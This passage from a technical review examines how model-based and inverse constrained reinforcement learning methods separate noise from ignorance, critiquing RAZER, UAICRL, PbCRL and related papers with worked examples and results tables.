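*Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, measures bias by absolute differences instead. An average absolute deviation can't exceed the standard deviation. For example, if four models predict costs of 0, 0, 0 and 8, the average absolute deviation from their mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 3.46. The expected bias is therefore at most $\sum_t \sqrt{I_t}$, which equals the penalty in $J$ when $\beta = 1$ and $\eta = 0$.

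Both results rely on the true system being a typical draw from the posterior, so they don't cover errors that all the models share, like the one on the cobbled street.

### An industrial plant and a wind turbine

Depeweg and colleagues tested the criterion on two simulators. One is the industrial benchmark, a public simulator that imitates properties of real industrial plants. Its controller adjusts three settings, two of which (velocity and gain) run from 0 to 100. The 30,000 recorded steps came from a policy that kept those two mostly between 40 and 60, so the model had to extrapolate over most of their range. The researchers trained policies with many combinations of weights, ran each policy in the true simulator for 100 steps, and recorded its average cost and model bias.

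Without any penalty, both cost and bias were high. In one example, the predicted and true costs diverged after about 20 steps. An ignorance weight of 4 kept them close and lowered the true cost. Across all the policies, raising the ignorance weight reduced the bias further but increased the average cost. Penalizing ignorance alone gave the best trade-offs, and adding a noise penalty made the results worse. A simpler penalty on the distance to the nearest training data showed the same pattern with worse trade-offs.

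If the posterior were exact, a penalty could not lower the true cost on average, because the policy with the lowest predicted cost would also have the lowest average true cost. The improvement therefore suggests that the unpenalized policy was fitted to errors in the model, which Depeweg and colleagues call overfitting.

The phrase "ignorance alone" is also not quite accurate, because the estimate of $I_t$ still contains some noise variance. With 25 simulated trips per network, this is equivalent to a noise weight of $\beta/5$, or 0.8 when the ignorance weight is 4.

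The wind turbine gave a different result. The data were about 5,000 steps from a controller that barely moved from its neutral position, and the aim was to maximize energy output. Policies with a noise weight of 7.5 gave the best trade-offs. Depeweg and colleagues explain that the noisy states are those where turbulence strongly affects the cost, so avoiding them makes sense.

The best noise weight was zero in one system and large in the other, which the researchers found by running the policies in the true simulators. An engineer with only a fixed batch of data can't do that, and has to choose the weights using knowledge of the system. The costs in these tests were operating costs or lost energy, and there was no safety limit.

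### A planner that seeks ignorance

*Mind the Uncertainty* (Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) reverses the sign of the ignorance term. Its method, RAZER, first appeared under another title at a 2021 robotics conference. It builds on PETS, a 2018 planner that simulates action sequences with an ensemble of networks and picks the sequence with the lowest average cost.

RAZER plans afresh at every step. In one experiment it sampled 128 action sequences, simulated them, kept the ten best, and sampled new sequences near those. After three rounds it executed only the first action and started again. To separate noise from ignorance, it simulates each sequence in two ways:

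- Many random trajectories switch between the networks from step to step. Each network predicts a bell curve for the next state, and the average variance of these curves measures the noise.
- Each network also predicts a trajectory without noise, by feeding its own mean prediction back in as the next input. The disagreement between the networks along these trajectories measures the ignorance.

If network $k$ predicts a mean $\mu_k$ and a variance $\sigma_k^2$, the ignorance at a step is

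$$\mathrm{Var}_k(\mu_k) + \mathrm{Var}_k(\sigma_k^2) .$$

The added term detects some disagreements that the ordinary variance split misses. For the €5 manoeuvre, the two models' variances are 0 and 25, so the measure is 156 instead of zero. But the two terms have different units, so converting euros to cents multiplies the first by 10,000 and the second by 100 million, which changes their relative weight.

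The planner's score is the expected cost, plus a weight times the standard deviation of the noise at each step, minus another weight times the square root of the ignorance. Unlike Depeweg and colleagues, RAZER measures noise and ignorance in predicted states instead of costs. Vlastelica and colleagues want a model that remains useful when the task changes, and they assume that noisy states are hard to control. They concede this is most questionable for the noise penalty. If a car's state included the positions of blowing leaves, the planner would penalize driving past trees, even though the leaves don't affect the cost.

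### A safety constraint on the whole distribution

RAZER also adds a large penalty for every step at which the predicted probability of entering an unsafe region exceeds a threshold $\delta$. For this penalty, Vlastelica and colleagues do not separate noise from ignorance, which they say would be neither necessary nor desirable.

Suppose the car expects to pass a parked van with a gap of 100 cm. The standard deviation of the gap is 30 cm from noise and 40 cm from ignorance, which combine to 50 cm. If both follow bell curves, the chance of hitting the van is 2.3 percent. Counting only the noise gives 0.04 percent, and counting only the ignorance gives 0.6 percent. The constraint should use the 2.3 percent figure, because a collision does the same damage whatever its cause.

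The constraint also means that the bonus only affects the choice among plans that already look safe. At the underpass the predicted violation probability is 0.5, so any reasonable threshold rules it out, however large the reward for ignorance.

Two details weaken the protection. The threshold applies to each step, so a hundred independent steps with a 1 percent risk each have a 63 percent chance of at least one violation. Limiting the risk over the whole trip to 1 percent would require a per-step threshold of about 0.0001. The random trajectories also switch networks at every step, so the predicted spread may be too narrow many steps ahead, where a persistent error would do the most harm.

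### RAZER's results

All four test environments were simulations. In BridgeMaze, an agent crosses lava by one of three bridges. The upper bridge is long and has walls, the lower one is shorter and has none, and the middle one is the shortest but has random gusts of wind. During training, PETS found the lower bridge and stopped exploring. RAZER found the same route but kept exploring and visited much more of the maze. Its coverage grew with the size of the ignorance bonus.

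Vlastelica and colleagues then gave both planners the well-trained model from this exploration. PETS now predicted some chance of crossing the middle bridge and reached the goal in only 58 percent of 50 runs. RAZER's noise penalty raised the success rate to as much as 96 percent. Very high penalties made the agent so cautious that it moved slowly and earned less reward.

The other tests gave similar results:

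- A robot arm had to carry a box across a table while noise loosened its grip in one area. With the noise penalty it slid the box through that area and lifted it afterwards. It dropped the box in less than 20 percent of 100 runs, even with considerable noise.
- A two-legged running robot suffered random disturbances above a certain speed. The noise penalty led to higher rewards sooner, and the safety constraint made the robot hit a low virtual ceiling far less often than under PETS.
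- A four-legged robot had to lean towards a target without touching a fragile object. It almost always obeyed the constraint, but followed its target slightly less accurately.

The arm and the four-legged robot planned with the true simulator instead of a learned model, so there was no ignorance to separate from the noise. In BridgeMaze, the model had been trained on plenty of data before the 96 percent result, so a penalty on total variance might have done about as well. The experiments support penalizing noise and exploring where ignorance is high, but they don't include a comparison showing how much separating the two contributes.

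### Two roads with equal total variance

Suppose the delivery car can take a busy road or a new road, with an expected €10 of damage on either, and the models all predict the same amount of noise for any given road. RAZER's score below uses costs instead of states.

| | Busy road | New road |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage | 10 | 10 |
| Noise variance | 16 | 9 |
| Ignorance variance | 9 | 16 |
| Total variance | 25 | 25 |
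| Depeweg's score, ignorance weight 1, noise weight 0 | 13 | 14 |
| Depeweg's score, both weights 1 | 15 | 15 |
| RAZER's score, both weights 1 | 11 | 9 |

Lower scores are better. A controller that penalizes only ignorance takes the busy road, RAZER takes the new one, and a controller that uses the total variance scores both equally. If damage above €20 counts as a violation, the probability of a violation is 2.3 percent on both roads, so RAZER's safety constraint does not distinguish between them either.

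### When to penalize ignorance and when to seek it

If the car can learn from its trips, it learns more on the new road, an advantage that the expected damage doesn't include. One trip there lowers the ignorance variance from 16 to 5.8, while one trip on the busy road lowers it only from 9 to 5.8. Suppose there is also a detour that always costs €10, and that the car eventually learns a road's average damage exactly and then takes the cheaper of that road and the detour. The average cost per trip would be about €8.40 after learning about the new road and €8.80 after learning about the busy one. With more ignorance, there is a greater chance that the road's average damage is far below the estimate, and the car can take the detour if the damage turns out to be high.

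With fixed data, the car can't use a surprise to revise its policy, so if the new road is worse than predicted, it will still take that road on every trip. Policy search makes this more likely, because it favours actions whose cost the model underestimates. Depeweg and colleagues worked with fixed data, while RAZER keeps collecting more, so their opposite signs for the ignorance weight don't contradict each other.

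Other algorithms show the same division. *UBP2* (2026) contrasts MOPO, which subtracts ignorance about the dynamics from the reward to keep a policy near its data, with RUNE, which adds ignorance about the reward to make better use of human feedback. The trade-off that Depeweg and colleagues found also appears in newer systems. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) found that a stronger ignorance penalty narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated reward in a legged-robot simulation, but lowered the imagined reward.

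Separating noise from ignorance matters more for a bonus than for a penalty. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that an agent rewarded for its prediction errors may keep returning to random states that it already understands well. At the crossing, a car rewarded this way would collect the bonus forever. The bonus can instead use either the variance of the models' means or mutual information to measure ignorance, and *EUBRL* (2025) gives a general formula that includes both as special cases. Mutual information is 0.51 nats on the new road and 0.22 on the busy one, so here the car would choose the new road with either measure.

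Some controllers seek uncertainty without any bonus for it. PILCO, a 2011 algorithm that learns to control machines from very little data, minimizes expected cost. Its cost function levels off far from the goal, so a state that is certainly far away has nearly the maximum cost, while an uncertain state has some chance of being close and so has a lower expected cost. Lines (2019), in *Disentangling Sources of Uncertainty for Active Exploration*, split PILCO's cost variance on three simulated balancing tasks. When PILCO learned efficiently, ignorance made up a large share of the variance under the policies it chose. This is only a correlation, but it fits the case for seeking ignorance while learning continues. Cost functions that level off also carry a risk, because a planner may come to prefer uncertain plans if all accidents above some severity have the same cost.

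### Whether fixed data require a split at all

A controller that avoids both noise and ignorance may not need to tell them apart. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) argue this in *One Risk to Rule Them All* for policies trained on a fixed dataset. Their algorithm, 1R2R, trains a policy on outcomes simulated by an ensemble of models, but makes bad outcomes more frequent than the models predict. One version uses the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst outcomes that make up a given fraction of the total.

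"One Risk to Rule Them All" proves that if the distributions are Gaussian and the value is linear in the next state, the variance of the value is proportional to the sum of the noise and ignorance variances. A single penalty on risk therefore penalizes both. For example, the average damage in the worst tenth of cases is €18.80 on both the busy road and the new road. The paper's algorithm, 1R2R, did well on standard benchmarks without noise, and on noisy tasks it limited bad outcomes better than earlier methods.

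This is a sensible default for a car that can only choose between accepting and avoiding a risk. But it fixes the relative weight of noise and ignorance, which would have been wrong for the industrial benchmark, where penalizing noise made the policies worse.

Separating noise from ignorance is more useful when the two call for different actions. *TRIAGE* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated robot arm that lifts a cube. One controller corrected the sensor readings when they were unusual, and reduced the arm's movements by 30 percent when errors in predicting its motion were large. Another controller applied both remedies whenever it detected either problem. The table shows the percentage of successful lifts in 1,000 attempts.

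| Disturbance | No remedy | Both remedies together | Separate remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | 63.8 | 80.6 | 94.2 |
| Cube twice as heavy | 72.4 | 70.1 | 84.2 |
| Both | 44.6 | 59.4 | 80.4 |

With the heavier cube, applying both remedies was worse than doing nothing, because it disturbed sensor readings that were already correct. This is good evidence for matching the remedy to the problem, but only indirect evidence for splitting variance or entropy into noise and ignorance. Kumar and colleagues call their signals aleatoric and epistemic, but the first is a distance from normal readings, which would usually indicate ignorance, and the second is an observed error, which can include noise. The correction also averaged five fresh readings of the simulator's exact state, a remedy rarely available to a real robot.

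### Agents without a dynamics model

Many agents learn to predict the total future reward of each action without simulating what will happen. In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) added uncertainty estimates to one such agent, the deep Q-network. They used three simple control games and five random seeds to compare dropout, an ensemble, an evidential network and a Gaussian process on top of a neural network.

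The agent chose each action by sampling from either its ignorance or the predicted noise. It either drew one plausible model and took the best action under that model (Thompson sampling), or drew a random outcome for each action from the noise and took the action with the best outcome. All the methods that estimate both noise and ignorance needed considerably fewer steps to learn with Thompson sampling. In two of the games, the agent also failed and restarted less often during training. After training, Thompson sampling gave higher rewards when the researchers disturbed the observations, actions or physics.

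The baseline in this comparison is easy to beat, though. Two of the games, CartPole and Acrobot, have deterministic physics in their standard versions, so draws from a noise estimate add randomness that corresponds to nothing in the game. The advantage over an agent that usually takes the best predicted action and occasionally a random one was much less clear.

During training, only the evidential network's ignorance estimate fell, while the others rose or failed to settle. This may be partly justified, since an improving agent reaches states it has never seen. But dropout and the ensemble were also poor at recognizing states made of pure random numbers, which should have been easy. The evidential network and the Gaussian process recognized them well, although the Gaussian process doesn't separate noise from ignorance.

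Charpentier and colleagues studied rewards, not safety limits. Thompson sampling alone would be dangerous at the underpass. Half of the car's models predict that the road is safe, so the car would draw one of them half the time and drive in. An agent that explores this way needs a separate safety constraint, and without a dynamics model it can't check that constraint by simulating the trip.

### Uncertain states and dangerous states

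The more recent *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) questions whether ignorance about the dynamics indicates danger at all. In its experiment, a simulated robot crossed a 10-metre square with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it detected with a laser scanner. The planner minimized the distance to the goal plus a weighted penalty, and Wang compared several penalties over 200 runs each.

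Without a penalty, 26 percent of runs ended in a collision. A penalty on the models' disagreement about the next state raised this to 30 percent at a weight of 1 and 34 percent at a weight of 5. A small network trained on past collisions, effectively a cost model, lowered the collision rate to 14 percent, and a penalty on closeness to the nearest obstacle lowered it to 1 percent. Disagreement had a correlation of only 0.11 with closeness to obstacles, and near moving obstacles the correlation was slightly negative. An obstacle's motion was easy to predict once the robot had seen it, so the models' predictions agreed there. The predictions disagreed more in open areas with little data, and the penalty pushed the robot away from those areas.

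The rise from 26 to 34 percent is less than two standard errors if we treat the runs as independent. Both conditions used the same layouts, though, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The planner's basic cost also did not include obstacles, so any penalty that did was bound to help. Wang limits the conclusion to settings where the robot sees only part of its surroundings and the cost changes abruptly.

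Even so, the result shows that the controllers in this section measure different kinds of ignorance. RAZER and Wang's penalty measure ignorance about states, whereas Depeweg and colleagues measure ignorance about costs. In an open car park, the models may disagree by half a metre about the car's position while all of them predict zero cost. Beside a wall, models that disagree by only 5 cm may disagree about whether the car scrapes it. A penalty on ignorance about costs would be zero in the car park and positive beside the wall, but Wang didn't test one.

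### Newer ways to use the split in simulation

A simulation can also leave ignorance out instead of penalizing it. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the usual method draws a new network at every step, which adds ignorance to the noise and makes simulated trajectories spread more widely than real ones. Their method, Infoprop, estimates how much of each random deviation comes from model error and removes that part.

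With the new road's figures, the simulated damage would normally have a variance of 25, of which 9 is noise. If a draw lands €10 above the mean, Infoprop attributes 9/25 of the deviation to noise and keeps €3.60. It then adds a random amount with a variance of 5.76, because this attribution is uncertain. Over many draws, the resulting damage has a variance of exactly 9. The entropy of the added amount measures how far ignorance has corrupted the step, and the simulation stops when the entropy of a single step or the running total exceeds a threshold.

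On standard robot benchmarks, this allowed much longer simulations and matched or beat the best comparable methods. It assumes that the models are right on average and don't underestimate the noise, so it can't correct an error that they all share. It is also unsuitable for checking a safety constraint, because leaving out the ignorance would make the chance of hitting the parked van appear to be 0.04 percent instead of 2.3 percent. A designer could train the policy on Infoprop's trajectories and check the constraint on trajectories that include both noise and ignorance.

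Noise and ignorance are harder to separate in many recent world models, because these models predict an internal code learned from camera images instead of positions and speeds. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) found that the variance predicted by one widely used model of this kind did not faithfully reflect the noise in the dynamics. It therefore trains a small, separate ensemble to predict the internal code and measures ignorance by how much the ensemble's members disagree.

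## Simulated trials with costs inferred from demonstrations and preferences

In most of the control trials above, a designer had written the cost function, and the only uncertainty was about where the controller's actions would lead. When nobody can write the cost function, the car can try to infer it from people who already drive well. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) does this in a simulator. It assumes the designer knows what reward the experts were pursuing, and it looks for a constraint that explains why they gave up some of that reward.

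### Learning a constraint from what experts avoid

The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Train a policy, the imitator, to earn as much reward as it can under the current cost model.
2. Update the cost model so that the experts' trajectories become cheaper and the imitator's become more expensive.

It stops when the imitator drives like the experts. The cost model usually outputs $\phi(s,a)$, the probability that an action is permitted, and $1-\phi$ serves as the cost. The second step comes from a model of the experts, in which they follow a trajectory $\tau$ with total reward $r(\tau)$ with probability

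$$p(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{r(\tau)} \prod_t \phi(s_t,a_t) ,$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To make the recorded trips more likely, the algorithm raises $\ln\phi$ along them and lowers it along the trips that the imitator currently prefers.

Suppose a tunnel earns a reward of 2 and a ring road earns 1. If both are permitted, the formula predicts that experts take the tunnel on 73 percent of trips. If they take it on only 10 percent, the best fit is $\phi = 0.04$ for the tunnel, a cost of 0.96. This cost means that experts use the tunnel far less than its reward predicts, not that 96 percent of tunnel trips end badly. If they are avoiding a toll that the designer left out of the reward, the toll will show up in the cost model as a danger. The entropy of $\phi$ therefore describes uncertainty about what experts permit themselves, which may differ from the noise in accidents.

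Liu and colleagues call the problem ill-posed, because many constraints explain the same trips equally well. If the experts had no reason to take a road, their trips don't show whether it is forbidden. Algorithms usually choose among the possible constraints by penalizing size, which favours the smallest set of prohibitions that explains the detours. This default is worrying in a safety system, because the flooded underpass would stay permitted even if a new delivery address made it an attractive route.

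The two steps also make training hard. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual formulation as inherently complex, with three nested optimizations. A simpler approach would add a learned penalty for danger to the reward, but Liu and colleagues show that a penalty may not carry over to a new place. Suppose the fast route earns 10 and the detour 9, and experts take the detour. A penalty of 1.5 on the fast route explains their choice. In another city where the detour earns only 8, the penalized fast route is still worth 8.5, so the car takes it. A constraint would keep the car off that route in both cities.

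### How UAICRL treats noise

Xu and Liu (2024) argue in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that earlier algorithms overlook noise, ignorance, or both. Their algorithm, UAICRL, deals with noise when training the policy and with ignorance when fitting the cost model.

For noise, it learns the whole distribution of a trip's total cost instead of the average alone. If $Z(s)$ is the random total cost from state $s$ onwards, $C$ is the next cost and $S'$ is the random next state, then $Z(s)$ has the same distribution as $C + \gamma Z(S')$. In the robot tests, a network represents this distribution by 64 quantiles and corrects them after simulated steps. The policy must then satisfy

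$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[Z\big] \le \epsilon ,$$

where CVaR averages the cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of trips. Suppose a trip costs 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The plain average is 1, and the average over the worst quarter is 4. With $\alpha = 0.95$ the figure is 1.05, hardly different from the plain average. Xu and Liu used 0.25 for two of their five simulated robots and 0.95 for the other three, so by their own definition the limit was almost indifferent to risk on those three.

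The cost limit $\epsilon$ is $10^{-8}$. Costs cannot be negative, so the average over the worst quarter (the CVaR) is at most four times the overall average, and a policy that truly met the limit on average would nearly meet it in the worst quarter too. The CVaR therefore matters mainly during training, while policies still break the limit, because it raises the estimated cost of risky actions. In the published pseudocode, the weight on costs depends on the average cost, not the CVaR.

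Xu and Liu also offer a proof that the distribution captures the noise, but the proof removes the noise by replacing the random next state with an average over next states. If two equally likely next states cost 0 and 10, that average is always 5. The algorithm avoids this mistake because it learns from sampled next states.

### How UAICRL treats ignorance

UAICRL uses dropout to sample several versions of the cost model and computes the mutual information between the model and the unknown label (permitted or not) of an unfamiliar trajectory. Xu and Liu subtract a multiple of this mutual information from the objective that separates expert from imitator trajectories, so that training reduces the model's ignorance. The mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the sampled models' predictions. Xu and Liu treat the predictive entropy as independent of the model's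 parameters and drop it, which leaves a bonus for high entropy in each sampled model. They lower the predictive entropy by adding generated trajectories with labels to the data.

The generator is a network that assigns a flow to every action in every state. Training makes the flow into each state match the flow out, with sinks at the final states of recorded trajectories. The generator then picks actions with probability proportional to their flow, which produces new trajectories towards the same final states. UAICRL trains one generator on expert trajectories and labels its output as permitted, and trains another on the imitator's trajectories and labels its output as forbidden.

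### Grids, robots and a highway

The first tests used three maps of 7 by 7 squares. The agent had to reach a target without entering forbidden squares. The simulator replaced its action with a random one with probability 0.01 at each step. Each cell of the table gives the violation rate, then the average reward earned before any violation. BC2L is a simple classifier that separates expert from imitator actions without the probability model above. VICRL represents ignorance by outputting a distribution over $\phi$.

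| Method | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ICRL | 0.53, 0.244 | 0.33, 0.532 | 0.63, 0.033 |
| BC2L | 0.33, 0.451 | 0.19, 0.716 | 0.58, 0.125 |
| VICRL | 0.35, 0.537 | 0.33, 0.310 | 0.45, 0.051 |
| UAICRL | 0.13, 0.650 | 0.09, 0.683 | 0.34, 0.359 |

UAICRL had the fewest violations on every map, although the simple classifier earned more reward in setting 2. Noise explains few of UAICRL's violations in setting 3. At the original rate of random actions, a ten-step trip had about a 10 percent chance of containing at least one. When Xu and Liu cut the rate to 0.001, that chance fell to about 1 percent, but UAICRL's violation rate rose from 0.34 to 0.38. Most of these violations must therefore come from a wrong constraint or a badly trained policy.

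The robot tests added random disturbances to five simulated robots, most of which had to avoid a region that was easy to enter. The table compares violation rates, averaged over four random seeds. The four comparison methods are the three above and GACL, which subtracts a learned penalty from the reward.

| Robot | Plain ICRL | Best of four rivals | UAICRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
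| Ant | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Walker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swimmer | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Pendulum | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.52 |

UAICRL earned the highest average reward on all five robots, and on Half-Cheetah it earned nearly three times as much as the next-best method. But it was clearly safer on only two of the robots. On Ant, three of the four other methods had fewer violations than UAICRL. On Walker, no method had any violations, so the methods can be compared only on reward.

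The "experts" in these trials were programs, since the released code, *Uncertainty-aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* by Jasonxu1225, trains an agent on the true constraint and records its trajectories as the expert demonstrations. That agent limits its average cost, whereas Xu and Liu justify the CVaR limit on the grounds that human experts are risk-averse. The robot results therefore can't show that the CVaR limit helps reproduce cautious human behaviour.

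A more realistic test used a simulator built on recordings of German motorway traffic, in which the algorithms had to infer a speed limit of 40 metres per second. UAICRL earned the most reward with a low violation rate. GACL broke the limit least often but drove too cautiously to earn much reward. When the experts also kept a minimum distance, UAICRL still did best, though it gave up considerable reward.

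In ablations that removed either the CVaR limit or the generated trajectories, UAICRL still generally beat competing methods on the robots. The generated trajectories made a clear difference on Half-Cheetah, Ant and Walker and a smaller one on the two simpler robots. To test policy training separately, Xu and Liu gave the agents the true constraint. Agents trained with the CVaR limit then committed fewer violations in most cases than those trained with a limit on the average cost, but were sometimes so cautious that they earned less reward.

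Later papers have often compared their methods with algorithms other than UAICRL. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) tested part of its method on Half-Cheetah against BC2L, GACL and one further algorithm. *ILCL* (2025) compared its method with three other constraint-learning methods, none of them UAICRL. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) ran VICRL under at least nine hyperparameter settings, which suggests that a fair comparison in this field can take considerable care. These papers don't contradict Xu and Liu, but Xu and Liu's own experiments remain the main evidence for their algorithm.

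### Lower measured ignorance without new knowledge

The good results do not show that UAICRL works for the stated reason. One problem is the bonus for entropy, which pushes every prediction towards 0.5. At the underpass, the sampled models split between 0.02 and 0.98, so most of the uncertainty is ignorance. At 0.5, all of the uncertainty counts as noise, even though the models have learned nothing about the underpass.

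The error is dropping the predictive entropy, which in practice is computed from the same sampled models and so changes whenever their parameters do. The identity used to split the uncertainty also implies that the total can never be lower than the noise term, so an algorithm cannot achieve both aims of raising the noise term and driving the total to zero.

The bonus's effect on safety depends on whether it is applied to whole trajectories or single steps. Xu and Liu's equations apply it to the label of a whole trajectory, which is permitted only if every step is. Over 1,000 steps, the product of the $\phi$ values is close to zero even if each step has $\phi = 0.99$. Entropy rises as this product climbs towards 0.5, which requires $\phi = 0.9993$ at each step. The bonus would thus cut the cost of an unfamiliar step from 0.01 to 0.0007 and make it look safer. Applied to single steps, the same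 bonus would pull $\phi$ down to 0.5. With a limit close to zero, the car would then avoid anything unfamiliar, which might prevent accidents through caution rather than knowledge.

The generated trajectories cannot supply the missing knowledge either. The generator uses only the recorded trips and the simulator's dynamics, and the dynamics add no information about the true constraint. Given the recordings, the mutual information between the generated labels and that constraint is therefore zero. Training a model on these labels as if they were real evidence will still make it more certain. On the road with ten safe passes, for example, copying each recording once lowers measured ignorance from 0.035 to 0.019 nats.

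Xu and Liu argue that the generator fills gaps in the recordings. On one of the small maps, plain ICRL forbade harmless squares only because the few recorded experts never crossed them. The generator produced a route that the recordings lacked, and UAICRL learned fewer unnecessary prohibitions. They also argue that generated data should help most with complex robots, because a fixed number of recordings covers less of their state space, and the ablation results support this.

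This is decent evidence that the generator's built-in assumption, that routes resembling the experts' are also permitted, is useful. Training on mirrored photographs helps an image classifier in the same way. But the assumption can fail where it matters most. If the expert generator finds a route to the depot through the tunnel, it labels the tunnel as permitted, even though the experts' avoidance of the tunnel was the only clue that it was dangerous.

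Neither Xu and Liu's paper nor its appendices include an ablation of the entropy bonus alone, which would show whether the bonus contributes anything. Their hyperparameter list omits the bonus's weight, the dropout rate and the number of sampled models, and they do not report mutual information before and after training.

### A constraint with a chosen confidence

A more direct way to handle ignorance is to choose a stricter constraint where ignorance is high, without trying to reduce it. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the user pick a confidence level $\lambda$ and aim for a constraint at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

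They define $\phi(\tau)$ as the share of people who would judge a trajectory safe and represent the uncertainty about this share by a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. The algorithm then uses a low quantile in place of the mean:

$$P\big(\phi(\tau) \ge \phi^*(\tau)\big) = \lambda .$$

Suppose the best guess is that 90 percent of people would accept a certain lane change. With little data, the distribution might be Beta(9, 1), and at 90 percent confidence the algorithm would use 0.77. With ten times as much data, the distribution would be Beta(90, 10), and the algorithm would use 0.86. More demonstrations therefore loosen the constraint, so a designer can keep collecting them until the policy earns enough reward.

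The weak point is that the training objective does not determine the width of the distribution, because it depends on the distribution only through the quantile $\phi^*$. Beta(9, 1) at 90 percent confidence and Beta(4.7, 1) at 70 percent both give 0.77, so they fit the demonstrations equally well. A sufficiently flexible network could therefore reach the same constraint whatever confidence the user asked for. Bengs and colleagues similarly found that training on ordinary labels cannot reward accurate estimates of a model's ignorance. Here, the width depends on the data through the design of the network, which compares a trajectory with each demonstration and adds up the results as fractional counts of evidence.

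On Walker, with 150 demonstrations, raising the chosen confidence from 30 to 90 percent reduced both violations and reward. At 80 percent confidence, going from 100 to 300 demonstrations raised the reward while violations stayed below 20 percent. At 70 percent confidence, violation rates fell below 30 percent on four of five robots, with the pendulum again the exception. Subramanian and colleagues averaged these results over 50 repetitions instead of the usual handful.

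They take these violation rates as confirmation of the confidence level, but the two measure different things. An algorithm that learned a slightly lax constraint every time, and broke the true one on 29 percent of trajectories, would pass the 30 percent test without ever learning a strict enough constraint. A better test would count the runs that produced a strict enough constraint, which should be at least 35 of the 50. They measured how well the predicted probabilities matched true labels on 500 simulated trajectories, and their method beat VICRL on four robots and tied with it on the pendulum. They concede that the method assumes infallible experts and cannot guarantee that a policy will respect the true constraint. They cite UAICRL but do not test it.

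### Preferences and rare, very costly trips

Comparisons are cheaper to collect than expert driving. An evaluator watches two trips and picks the safer one, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the choices into costs by assuming that

$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,C(\tau_1)-C(\tau_2)}} .$$

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue that costs learned this way understate danger when a few trips are far worse than the rest. Such heavy tails are common because one failure tends to cause more, as when a robot hits an obstacle and stays tangled in it.

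For example, suppose a policy's four trips have true costs of 0, 0, 0 and 40, and the limit on the average cost is 5. The average is 10, so the policy is unsafe. A cost model that gives the trips −1, −1, −1 and +1, with a learned limit of 0, ranks them correctly and puts each on the right side of the limit. But the average of these learned costs is −0.5, which is below the learned limit, so the policy passes.

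Their remedy, PbCRL, uses safe/unsafe labels as well as comparisons and requires the cost of an unsafe trip to exceed the limit by a margin $\delta$, called the dead zone. The loss for an unsafe trip changes from $-\ln\sigma(C)$ to $-\ln\sigma(C-\delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $\delta = 3$, a cost of 4 gives the same loss that a cost of 1 gave before. If training raises the fourth trip's cost to 4, the average becomes 0.25 and the policy correctly fails.

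Li and colleagues prove that the margin gives the learned costs a heavier right tail, but they mean only that high costs become more probable. Shifting a bell curve to the right would satisfy that definition too. The same margin applies to unsafe trips with true costs of 6 and 40, so the average may be about right while the tail is wrong. That is good enough for a limit on average cost, but a CVaR limit such as UAICRL's would need an accurate tail.

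The trials compared average true costs on six simulated robot tasks, with five seeds each. The competing methods included RLSF, which learns from segment labels.

| Task (limit) | Policy given the true cost | PbCRL | Plain Bradley–Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 20.7 | 18.5 | 27.0 | 8.2 |
| Push (35) | 36.2 | 34.9 | 41.9 | 20.1 |
| Button (40) | 38.3 | 37.5 | 50.8 | 4.3 |
| Half-Cheetah (5) | 4.8 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
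| Humanoid (5) | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| Walker (5) | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The plain model broke the limit on five tasks, and PbCRL broke it on none. The largest gaps are in the first three tasks, where robots have to avoid collisions. On Walker, where the limit concerns speed, the plain model stayed within the limit and earned more reward than PbCRL. RLSF was safe on every task, but on the Goal task it earned about a quarter of PbCRL's reward.

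On Goal and Push, a margin of 1 worked well, while 0.1 was too small and 2 made the robot overcautious. During policy training, PbCRL adjusts the margin until the predicted share of unsafe trips matches the share that evaluators report. Without this stage and its new labels, the average cost on Goal rose from 18.5 to 22.7, above the limit.

PbCRL also rewards the cost model for a high "signal-to-noise" ratio, defined as the variance of the learned costs divided by the entropy of the preference labels. This term sped up training, but label entropy does not measure noise in the sense used here. If the order of the two trips is random, evaluators will prefer the first about half the time, and the label entropy will be close to $\ln 2$ even if they never make a mistake.

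Li and colleagues assume that evaluators' judgements contain no errors. If someone wrongly marks a harmless trip as unsafe, the dead zone pushes its cost up as strongly as it would for a crash. PbCRL also has no measure of ignorance, so it gives no warning about kinds of accident absent from the labelled trips.

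## Trials of pessimistic safety limits and fallback controllers

PbCRL has no measure of ignorance, but a cost model that has one still needs a rule for acting on it. Most systems use one of three. The first raises the cost estimate where the models in an ensemble disagree:

$$\tilde c = \bar c + \lambda\,\sigma \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tilde c = \max_m c_m .$$

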